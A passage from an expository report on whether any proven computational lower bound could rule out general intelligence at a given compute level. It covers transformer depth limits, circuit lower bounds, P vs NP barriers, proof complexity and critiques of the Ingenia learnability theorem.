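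*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first proof of a minimum size for transformers with several layers that doesn't rely on unproved conjectures. It shows that a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot compose a certain chain of L functions unless its size grows with the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a small transformer can do the task. The proof treats parts of the prompt as players who pass short messages for L rounds. It finds inputs that have different correct answers but lead to identical messages, so a small transformer with L layers gives the same answer to all of them.

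The numbers in the theorem are far too weak to exclude any real machine. It applies only when

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where H is the number of heads, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per value and n is the length of the prompt. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. If H × d × p is 1,000, which would be a tiny transformer, the theorem takes effect only for prompts of at least 10^768 tokens.

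Writing out intermediate steps avoids the limit. If the model first writes "1923", it can read that number on the next pass and look up the winner, Robert Millikan. Chen and colleagues show that a small single-layer transformer can compose all L functions by writing L steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested this kind of effect on problems such as finding the result of a series of shuffles. Small transformers that wrote out their steps were right every time, at every length tested, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps. Erasing the steps of larger open models lowered their scores on two mathematics tests by 52 to 82 percentage points.

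Written steps take time, and some tasks require a minimum number of them. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study an idealised language model that can pass only a fixed amount of information forward for each token it writes. They prove that it needs a number of tokens proportional to the input's length to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, or whether a route exists between two points in a network. In their experiments, GPT-5.2's token use on these tasks also grew roughly in proportion to the input's length, and it did much worse when they limited how many tokens it could use. The minimum is modest, since a person has to look at every digit too.

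### Stronger theorems from 2026

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the method of Chen and colleagues to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less compute. A small model with too few ordinary attention layers cannot compose the functions, even with an exponential number of linear attention layers added.

Some newer designs save computation by compressing everything they have read into a summary of fixed size. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, study whether such designs can read a list of n bits followed by a number i, and then give the ith bit. Because i comes last, the summary has to preserve the whole list. They prove that no fixed number of small layers can do this, even with infinitely precise numbers. An ordinary transformer needs only one small layer, because it can look back at the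 whole text. The machine running the transformer still has to store that text, so the theorem doesn't show that transformers need less memory. It also doesn't show that general intelligence needs much memory, because few people could recall any chosen bit of a random list of 64 after hearing it once.

The theorem with the most dramatic numbers concerns ReLU networks, a basic type of neural network in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proves that removing a single layer can make a network exponentially larger. For every k of at least 2, there is a function of d inputs that a network with k + 1 layers can compute with about d⁴ units per layer. With only k layers, even a rough approximation takes more than

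2^d / (2d(k − 1))

units in some layer. For 100 inputs and k = 3, that is about 3 × 10^27 units, compared with something like 100 million for the deeper network.

The inputs in Safran's main theorem are exponentially far from zero, unlike real data. For larger k, proving the same result without such inputs would require solving hard open problems about Boolean circuits. The next section explains why those problems are so difficult. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for a general-purpose computer, which can run an extra layer by taking a little more time.

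*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) proves that, for some very wide transformers, computing the output takes about as much arithmetic as a separate large matrix multiplication for every head in every layer. A method that uses only the arithmetic operations the proof allows can't save much by sharing work between heads. The result is about the work needed to run a transformer, not what the transformer can do, so like the compute needed to simulate a brain, it isn't a minimum for intelligence.

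### "Hallucination Stations"

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues more broadly that a language model can only be right by accident on a task that needs more steps than the model takes. For a prompt of N tokens, they calculate that a model performs about N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. One small model they measured used about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whatever the prompt asked. Their theorem states that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that take n³ steps or more, where n is the size of the task and is smaller than N. They also apply this to AI agents, and claim that one agent generally cannot check another's work on such tasks.

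Hwayne, a commenter on the discussion site Lobsters, objects that *Hallucination Stations* confuses the computation for one token with the computation for the whole answer. A processor does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, but it can sort a long list by running for many cycles. A language model can likewise write as many tokens as the task needs. The commenter also points out that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

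The examples in *Hallucination Stations* support both objections. Sikka and Sikka use matrix multiplication as a task of n³ steps, but that is how many the school method takes. Faster methods have existed since the 1960s, just as Karatsuba's trick is faster than ordinary long multiplication. Checking a product is easier than computing it, because one can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers, which takes about n² steps, and repeat until the chance of missing an error is negligible. Sikka and Sikka also say that verifying the shortest tour of 20 cities means comparing about 10^17 routes. But a method from 1962 finds the shortest tour in about 400 million steps, far fewer than the 109 billion operations their small model used on 17 tokens.

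Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, escape the limit. They argue that each step has the same limited complexity and that the token budget is too small for many tasks. A budget can be too small, but people can increase it. They also concede that several models working together can do more than one model alone. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, quotes Vishal Sikka as saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

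Tomlinson and colleagues give a sound version of the argument. If every method for a task takes at least t steps, and a transformer takes about n² steps per token, the transformer must write at least about t/n² tokens to do the task. This sets a minimum running time but doesn't prove that the task is impossible. The bound is also hard to use because almost no specific, practical problems have been proved to need a large t.

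### Costly and necessary

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed impossibility theorems relevant to AI in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some were too specific or depended on hidden assumptions that limited their use. The theorems about minimum sizes have similar problems. The ones about perceptrons and transformers apply to a fixed design, so a machine can avoid them by adding a layer or taking more steps. The theorems of Raz and of Brown and colleagues cover every program, but only for tasks that people do badly or cannot do at all.

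Making the tasks easier doesn't help establish a limit for AGI, because easier tasks have smaller proven minimums. Suppose a very able person could learn a secret parity of 20 bits in their head. Raz's formula would require only 16 bits of memory for that task, which every computer has. A compute limit for AGI needs a single task that has a high proven minimum at a level every general intelligence must reach.

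Remembering arbitrary material, as in the random vocabulary test, is perhaps the most promising candidate. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second of study, a person would need about 73 hours to learn more than a Commodore 64 can hold. If the person still remembered that much days later, the same counting argument would prove that no program on the Commodore 64 could match them.

But it isn't clear that a general intelligence has to pass such a test. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form lasting memories of new facts, so he would have failed badly. He could still hold a conversation and solve problems, and he scored above average on intelligence tests.

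## Why are stronger lower bounds so hard to prove?

Mathematicians have known since 1949 that nearly every yes-or-no task on n bits needs an enormous circuit. Yet for tasks that anyone can usefully describe, they can only prove minimum circuit sizes slightly larger than the input. A compute limit for AGI would have to come from a task that people can describe and carry out.

### Most functions need huge circuits

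A Boolean function of n bits outputs 0 or 1 for each of its 2^n possible inputs. These outputs form a table of 2^n bits, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. There are far fewer small circuits, because a short list of each gate's operation and two input signals is enough to specify one. A gate with two inputs can perform any of 16 operations, so recording the operation takes four bits.

The truth table of a 20-bit function has 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. A circuit of 25,000 gates takes about 830,000 bits to describe, at about 33 bits per gate, so there are at most about 2^830,000 circuits of this size. Fewer than one in 2^200,000 of the functions can therefore have such a circuit. Claude Shannon devised this counting argument. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) states more generally that almost all functions of n bits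 need about 2^n/n gates, which is about 52,000 gates for 20 bits and more than 10^28 for 100 bits.

No function of n bits needs many more than 2^n/n gates. An abstract in *Reports tagged with circuit lower bound*, a page of the online complexity theory archive ECCC, gives upper and lower bounds on the number of gates the hardest such function needs. Both are 2^n/n multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as n grows.

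The counting argument doesn't identify any particular hard function. A function of 100 bits chosen by tossing a coin 2^100 times would almost certainly be hard, but nobody could write it down. Researchers therefore look for hard functions that are explicit, which usually means that a reasonably fast program can compute them or at least check an answer.

### Bounds for explicit functions

If a function depends on all n of its input bits, its circuit needs at least n − 1 gates, because each gate combines only two signals into one. Most stronger bounds come from a technique called gate elimination. Suppose an AND gate reads one of the input bits directly. Fixing that bit to 0 forces the gate to output 0, so we can delete the gate and simplify every gate that reads its output. A typical proof shows that every circuit for the function has an input bit that can be fixed to remove at least three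 gates, and that the remaining function is hard enough to repeat the step. Fixing nearly all n bits removes nearly 3n gates, so the circuit must have had at least that many.

Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, trace the record circuit lower bound from 2.5n in 1977 to 3n in 1984. More than thirty years passed before anyone beat 3n. Li and Yang proved 3.1n − o(n) in 2022, where o(n) becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. In 2026 Mishra and Santhanam raised the record to almost exactly 4n. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension*, the form of gate elimination that researchers used to get just past 3n cannot reach 5n.

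In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved a bound that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of n. The task is element distinctness, which means deciding whether all the items in a list are different. For a list of 2^w items of 2w bits each, with n bits in total, a circuit needs more than

n × (w^η − 3) / 4

gates once w is large enough. Here η is some positive constant, and w is roughly log₂ n, so the minimum grows like n(log n)^η. The result was part of a long paper on matrix multiplication. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI had not pointed it out, and that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a different kind of network. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies a checked proof that one can turn any circuit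 of s gates into such a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so the bound also holds for ordinary circuits.

Theorists had wanted a bound like this for about fifty years, but it hardly constrains a real machine. A 1,000-character question is about 8,000 bits long. Even with a bound of 4n, the proven minimum for an input that long would be 32,000 gates, which any computer can evaluate in about a second.

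### Tasks that provably need more time

Much stronger bounds exist for tasks built to be hard. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems with more time. For example, a computer can do some tasks in about n³ steps but not in n².

The proof resembles Legg's opposite sequence. The task is to read the text of a program, run that program on its own text for up to t steps, and output the opposite of its answer. Suppose some program always did this correctly in well under t steps. When given its own text, it would have to output the opposite of its output, which is impossible. But a computer can do the task in slightly more than t steps by running the program it is given.

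This theorem covers every program, needs no unproved assumptions, and holds for t as large as anyone likes. However, the task is artificial because its only purpose is to contradict programs. To get a compute limit for AGI from the theorem, one would have to show that every general intelligence can predict what arbitrary programs do over t steps, and people can do this in their heads only for very small t.

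The hierarchy theorem can still help prove other bounds when combined, surprisingly, with fast algorithms. The main example uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of setting variables to true or false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x or y or not z". The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that for some constant c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps to solve 3-SAT with n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that also counts the solutions, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within days.

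Wu and Wang (2026) show in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* how fast counting leads to a lower bound. A version of the hierarchy theorem guarantees a task for which even checking a guessed solution takes more than 2^(n/2) steps. This task can be written as a huge 3-SAT problem in which a simple rule generates each clause. Suppose a small circuit could give the value of any variable in a solution. A checker could then guess that circuit, connect three copies of it to the rule, and use a fast counting algorithm to count the clauses that fail. A count of zero would confirm the solution in fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, which the hierarchy theorem rules out, so no such small circuit can exist.

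OpenAI used this method to find a function of m bits that needs at least about m√(log m) gates for infinitely many values of m. But the function's outputs are the bits of that gigantic solution, so it is almost as artificial as the hierarchy theorem's tasks.

The refutation also removed the support for many other lower bounds. For instance, researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that no method of finding k people in a network who are all friends with each other is much faster than trying every group of k. Such conclusions may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, but they no longer follow from anything known. A compute limit that rested on an unproved hypothesis could lose its support just as suddenly.

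### Relativisation

The best-known open question about lower bounds is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. For problems in NP, the computer only has to be able to check a proposed solution that quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 people means looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a list much faster than by trying every group. Proving that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length would prove that P ≠ NP.

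In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why the hierarchy theorem's method cannot settle the question on its own. The method runs programs and reverses their answers without examining how they work, so it would still work if every computer had an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. Such proofs are said to relativise.

Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The first is an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem. Computers with that oracle can solve everything in PSPACE quickly, so being able to check guesses adds nothing. The second oracle hides strings. Checking a guess takes one question, but finding a hidden string of n bits may take 2^n questions. A relativising proof would have to hold with both oracles, so it cannot show either that P = NP or that P ≠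 NP.

### Natural proofs

Arguments about circuits can avoid this barrier because they examine the gates. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier, which applies to many of these arguments. A typical circuit proof picks out a property of functions and shows that the target function has it but that no function with a small circuit does. Razborov and Rudich call the proof natural if the property meets three conditions:

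- **Usefulness:** no function with a small circuit has the property.
- **Largeness:** a sizeable share of all functions have it.
- **Constructivity:** a computer can test for it in a time no greater than a fixed power of the length of the function's table.

Such a property would break strong cryptography. A pseudorandom function generator turns a secret key into a function that has a small circuit but is supposed to look random. An attacker could test the function's table for the property. A truly random function would often pass because the property is large, but the function made from the key would never pass because the property is useful. The attacker could therefore tell the two apart, which the generator is supposed to make infeasible. The table has 2^n entries, so the test is slow, but for a long key it would still be far faster than any attack is supposed to be.

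If sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a function in NP needs circuits larger than every fixed power of n. Such functions exist if certain ciphers are hard enough to break.

### Proofs that avoid the barriers

A proof can avoid the natural-proofs barrier by using a property that very few functions have. Diagonalisation does this by building one special function that contradicts every program or circuit in turn. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks two proofs from 23 November 2026 get past the barrier this way.

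Those proofs concern algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, the determinant has an algebraic circuit whose size is at most a fixed power of n. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the permanent has no such circuit. Researchers had regarded this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent must have size at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)), ignoring a constant in the exponent. The best known circuits are much larger, at about 2^n.

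A day later, the same OpenAI paper that contained the element distinctness bound proved that an algebraic circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices. OpenAI had already found a method with the same exponent, so this settled the exponent for algebraic circuits. But Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that nobody has proved the bound for Boolean circuits. Computers work with bits, so a program can use the individual digits of a number, which an algebraic circuit cannot do.

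Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he never expected the matrix bound to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and that he now feels "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow, writing eight days later, expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show, among other things, that no neural network of moderate size can solve the friends problem, whatever its weights, and he says nobody understands computation well enough for that. A commenter replies that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, since a proof has to rule out any denser arrangement. Mathematicians proved it with techniques that had not existed when Kepler posed it.

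### Short proofs and long ones

The barriers rule out particular methods, while researchers in proof complexity ask whether a lower bound has any proof of manageable length in a given formal system. By Chaitin's theorem, some true claims about program length have no proof at all in a given system. A true claim that circuits of a fixed size cannot compute a function does have a proof, which lists every circuit of that size with an input on which it fails, but the list may be far too long to write down.

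A single finite formula can express the claim that some circuit with s gates computes f. One set of true-or-false variables describes the circuit by giving each gate's operation and sources. Another set gives the value of every gate on each of the 2^n inputs. The clauses require each value to follow from the gate's operation and the values of its sources, and the last gate's value to match f's truth table on every input. The formula is satisfiable exactly when such a circuit exists, so a proof that it is unsatisfiable is a proof that f needs more than s gates.

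A formula stating that some circuit of 100 gates computes a given function of 10 bits needs about 1,800 variables to describe the circuit and another 102,400 for the gates' values on all 1,024 inputs. The formula is easy to write down, but a proof that no such circuit exists could have up to 2^1,800 entries if it listed every circuit.

Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, describe the main conjecture about such formulas and name it after Jan Krajíček and Razborov. It concerns Extended Frege, a strong standard system that has the rules of textbook propositional logic and also lets a proof introduce abbreviations. According to the conjecture, Extended Frege has no short proof that any function needs circuits larger than every fixed power of n. A proof is short if its length is at most a fixed power of the formula's length. By Shannon's argument,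 almost every function does need such circuits, so nearly all of these formulas are unsatisfiable. If the conjecture is right, Extended Frege has no short proof that any of them is unsatisfiable.

The conjecture is open, but researchers have proved similar statements for weaker proof systems. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* credits Razborov with proving one for an extended version of resolution, a simple system that combines clauses. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (2023) gives such results for a system that reasons with polynomial inequalities.

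*The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) studies Polynomial Calculus Resolution (PCR), a proof system that derives new polynomial equations from old ones. The rank principle is a basic fact of linear algebra: combining fewer than m rows of numbers cannot produce m independent rows. PCR can prove this principle only with very long proofs. The paper shows that a counterexample to the principle would provide a small circuit for any function. A short PCR proof that some function has no small circuit would therefore lead to a short PCR proof of the rank principle. No such short proof of the principle exists, so PCR cannot efficiently prove a strong circuit lower bound for any function.

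Garlík and colleagues extended this approach to algebraic circuits. They show that PCR has no short proof that any polynomial needs large algebraic circuits. But they show that a stronger system, VNC², can prove one of the best lower bounds then known, which is for circuits that compute the permanent with a fixed number of layers. That proof requires reasoning about determinants and ranks, which is possible in VNC². Garlík and colleagues suspect that an algebraic version of the conjecture holds for VNC², so that it cannot prove such bounds when the number of layers is unrestricted. If they are right, the November proofs about the permanent must use reasoning that is not possible in VNC².

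A compute limit may still be provable despite these results. Mathematicians normally work in much stronger systems, such as ZF, where a theorem may have a short proof even if it has none in Extended Frege. But the results do suggest that a proof would need more powerful ideas than these weaker systems can express.

### How small a machine could do this?

The minimum circuit size problem is the closest formal match to this report's question. The problem is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes a function, given the function's full table and the number s. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it on every row of the table, so the problem is in NP. Nobody knows whether it is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any other problem in NP.

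A fast test for whether a function needs more than s gates would break strong cryptography. The property "needs more than s gates" is useful by definition and large by Shannon's argument. A fast test would also make it constructive, and a property that is all three can be used to attack pseudorandom functions. Most researchers therefore expect that no fast test exists.

In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved a stronger result about a version with partial tables, in which some rows are blank and the circuit may output anything there. He showed that this version is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so a fast method for it would give fast randomised methods for everything in NP. Rahul Ilango had earlier shown that this version has no fast method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Hirahara's proof doesn't need that hypothesis, which has now failed.

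A partial table is the better model of a test for general intelligence, because a test specifies the right answers to some questions and leaves the rest of a program's behaviour open. Hirahara's theorem makes it unlikely that any fast general method could take such a specification and find the smallest circuit that meets it. But the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular table. It also doesn't establish how hard it is to find a good program for human behaviour, and the next section discusses a claimed proof about that.

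The tables are also far too big to write out. At five bits per character, a table with a row for every possible 100-character question would have 2^500 rows. A proof about such a table would have to rely on a short description of it.

### Growth and finite machines

A sceptic can object that most of complexity theory addresses the wrong question. Its theorems describe how the computation a task requires grows with the size of the input, while a compute limit concerns one machine of fixed size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess on boards of any size takes exponential time. Their theorem gives no bound for the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which has a finite number of positions.

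The results of late 2026 show how large this gap can be. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) examines the constants in the proof and also finds no guaranteed saving at any practical size. The element distinctness bound has the same weakness. Its formula gives a positive number only when w^η is greater than 3, and nobody has worked out a value for η. If η were 0.1, w would have to exceed 59,049, and the list would have more than 10^17,000 items.

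Complexity theorems also usually concern the worst case. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing programs work well on the problems people care about. A sensible test for AGI draws tasks at random and allows some mistakes, so a useful theorem would have to show that every small machine fails on a large share of the tasks. This is harder to prove than that each machine fails on at least one.

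The objection doesn't apply to every theorem, because some lower bounds hold for a definite size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved one, published in 2002. It involves a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. Any circuit that can decide whether each statement of up to 610 characters is true must have at least 10^125 gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe. The language is so expressive that short statements in it can describe extremely hard functions. People cannot decide all these statements either, so the theorem doesn't exclude any machine from general intelligence.

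For more ordinary tasks, finite bounds are harder to prove than bounds on growth, because the proof must account for constants and small terms that can be ignored when studying growth. Finite bounds are also usually very low. The matrix bound applies at every size, and it shows that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions. At 25,000 operations a second, a Commodore 64 with enough memory attached could do that many in under two minutes.

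Yianni and Allahyar's proof also gives an exact minimum for 3-SAT problems of a given size. The smallest problems for which it improves on the elementary bound of n − 1 gates, where n is the number of bits needed to write the problem down, have 8,191 clauses and take 344,022 bits, or about 43 kilobytes. Known methods could need more steps than any computer will ever perform to solve the worst of these problems, but the proven minimum is only 358,062 gates. A machine that evaluated a million gates a second would take about a third of a second to evaluate that many.

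## Has anyone proved general intelligence out of reach at any level of compute?

No one has proved that general intelligence is impossible for a computer of any size. Such a proof would mean that any compute limit is enough to rule out general intelligence, without the lower bounds that are so hard to prove. For a typed test of limited length, no such proof is possible. If a person can pass the test, so can some version of Ned Block's table of prepared replies, and a computer needs only enough memory to store it.

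The table would be far too big to build, but it restricts what an impossibility proof could show. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that no ordinary computer can carry out the process of human thought. Even if he is right, a big enough table could produce the same typed replies without carrying out that process. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts arguments like Penrose's by the kind of limit they involve, and finds that a surprisingly large number involve a limit on learning. According to these arguments, a suitable program may exist, but no language model could become one by learning from a feasible amount of data.

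### The Ingenia theorem

In the most precise argument about learning, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, announce a formal proof that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. They call Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning:

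> Given a number K and random examples from a distribution D, find a program of at most K bits that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

The distribution D specifies how likely each combination of situation and behaviour is, and K is the memory available for storing the program. "Slightly" better than chance means an advantage of at least 1/n^d, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and d is a fixed number. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, and people might choose either of two in any given situation. A random choice is then right 25% of the time. With n = 1,000 and d = 1, Ingenia's program only has to be right 25.1% of the time. The learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is also at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

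The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string of n bits with a label, 0 or 1. Either some fast program of at most k bits always gives the right label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to decide which is true. For strings of 1,000 bits, "noticeably" could mean an advantage of one in three billion.

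This is hard when, for example, the label is one bit of an encrypted version of the string. A short program that contains the key is always right, but the labels look like coin tosses to anyone without it. Hirahara's 2022 paper on partial tables also proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, again under randomised reductions.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

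1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run the learning method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method must eventually produce something better than chance. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can beat chance, so every attempt fails the test. Suppose the method succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and its successful programs are right 51% of the time. A thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success, and a million fresh examples per attempt would be enough to distinguish 51% from 50%. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, AI-by-Learning has none either. Van Rooij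 and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude that human-like AI is "possible in principle but provably infeasible". In their view, existing AI systems are "decoys" that seem human only because people haven't tested them critically enough. They reach the same conclusion about single abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

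They also say that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but this can be true of a system that rarely makes mistakes. There are 2^100 situations that take 100 bits to describe. A program that made a mistake in one out of every million would be wrong in more than 10^24 of them, and few people would notice.

Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out running a human-like program on a small machine, because the theorem assumes that such a program of at most K bits exists, and that program could be fast.

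The theorem also stops applying if Ingenia has unlimited computing power, because it could then try every program of up to K bits and keep one that fits the examples. In the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, only about 70,000 examples would almost certainly eliminate every program of up to 1,000 bits that is wrong more than 1% of the time. The obstacle is the time it takes to try some 2^1,000 programs.

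### One distribution or all of them?

Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, published in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem, identifies the flaw in the proof. The proof runs Ingenia's learning method on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, where the labels might come from a cipher. A method that is excellent at learning human behaviour could fail on those examples, and the four steps would then give the wrong answer. The proof therefore works only if the method can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for these distributions and also for human behaviour, which is all that Ingenia's method has to learn from.

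Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people see have regularities that random pixels lack. If D can be any distribution, the theorem is correct, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything that fast programs can compute. Computer scientists have known this in broad terms since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984.

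Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about people. One could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet photographs" and every step would still hold. The proof would then show that ImageNet is unlearnable, but a neural network learned to classify its photographs in 2012. By the same substitution, the proof would show that no system can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about as easy as a visual task can be.

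Children are another counterexample. Van Rooij and colleagues allow any learning method and grant that the brain computes, so a child's brain counts as a learning method. It learns to behave like a human within about twenty years, largely from examples of what other people do. If the theorem applied to human behaviour in particular, it would imply that children can't learn this.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic problem hard because such problems are hard in general. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, but if each clause contains only two variables, a fast method always works. He also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the work of real engineers. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but letting D be any distribution may have made it harder.

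Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues consider it significant that a computer must be able to sample the distribution D efficiently. He answers that this condition excludes too little, since it still allows distributions in which people mostly produce gibberish.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established, without replying to Guerzhoy, and use it to argue that psychologists shouldn't replace human participants with AI systems. They also write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The theorem can't support such a prediction, because it only describes how the difficulty grows with n. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the paper, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources AI systems "won't even be able to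 get close" to human-level cognition.

### Why built-in preferences matter

The no-free-lunch theorem shows how much learning depends on the distribution. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways. Suppose a learner sees the right labels for half of these combinations and has to guess the rest. If coin tosses had determined all the labels, the ones it saw would not help it guess the others, and it would get about half of its guesses wrong, or a quarter of all the combinations. Averaged over every possible labelling, its error is therefore 25%, so for at least one labelling its expected error must be 25% or more. This holds for every learning method, even one with unlimited computing power.

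The theorem has little bearing on learning in practice, because the tasks people care about are not a random selection of all possible labellings. A learning method does well if its built-in assumptions, or inductive bias, suit the data. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, so it checked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, argues that large models acquire a very general inductive bias from their training. According to the review, they roughly approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which gives more weight to short programs, but the gap is still large and they do less well on data unlike their training data.

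A proof that AGI is unlearnable would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour well enough. Guerzhoy admits that people may never find a good one, but nobody has proved this.

One could try to repair the Ingenia theorem by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow many algorithms, perhaps including ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that people can't do much of this in their heads, and that on paper they write down intermediate steps. Learning may be easy if the examples include those steps, and the task may become unnatural if they don't. It is impossible to learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key used only once, but nobody would expect a general intelligence to do so.

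In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe. A third possibility is that evolution solved one moderately sized case of a problem that becomes infeasible only at larger sizes, since intractability describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size.

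### Is human intelligence beyond mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the broader claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They say their argument isn't about speed or hardware. If they are right, any compute limit, however high, is enough to rule out AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith first published their argument as a book in 2022. They start from the idea that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment. Such a system keeps evolving and never settles into a fixed set of possible states, so they hold that mathematics can model it only partially and approximately. Because computers can only run mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can reproduce everything the system does.

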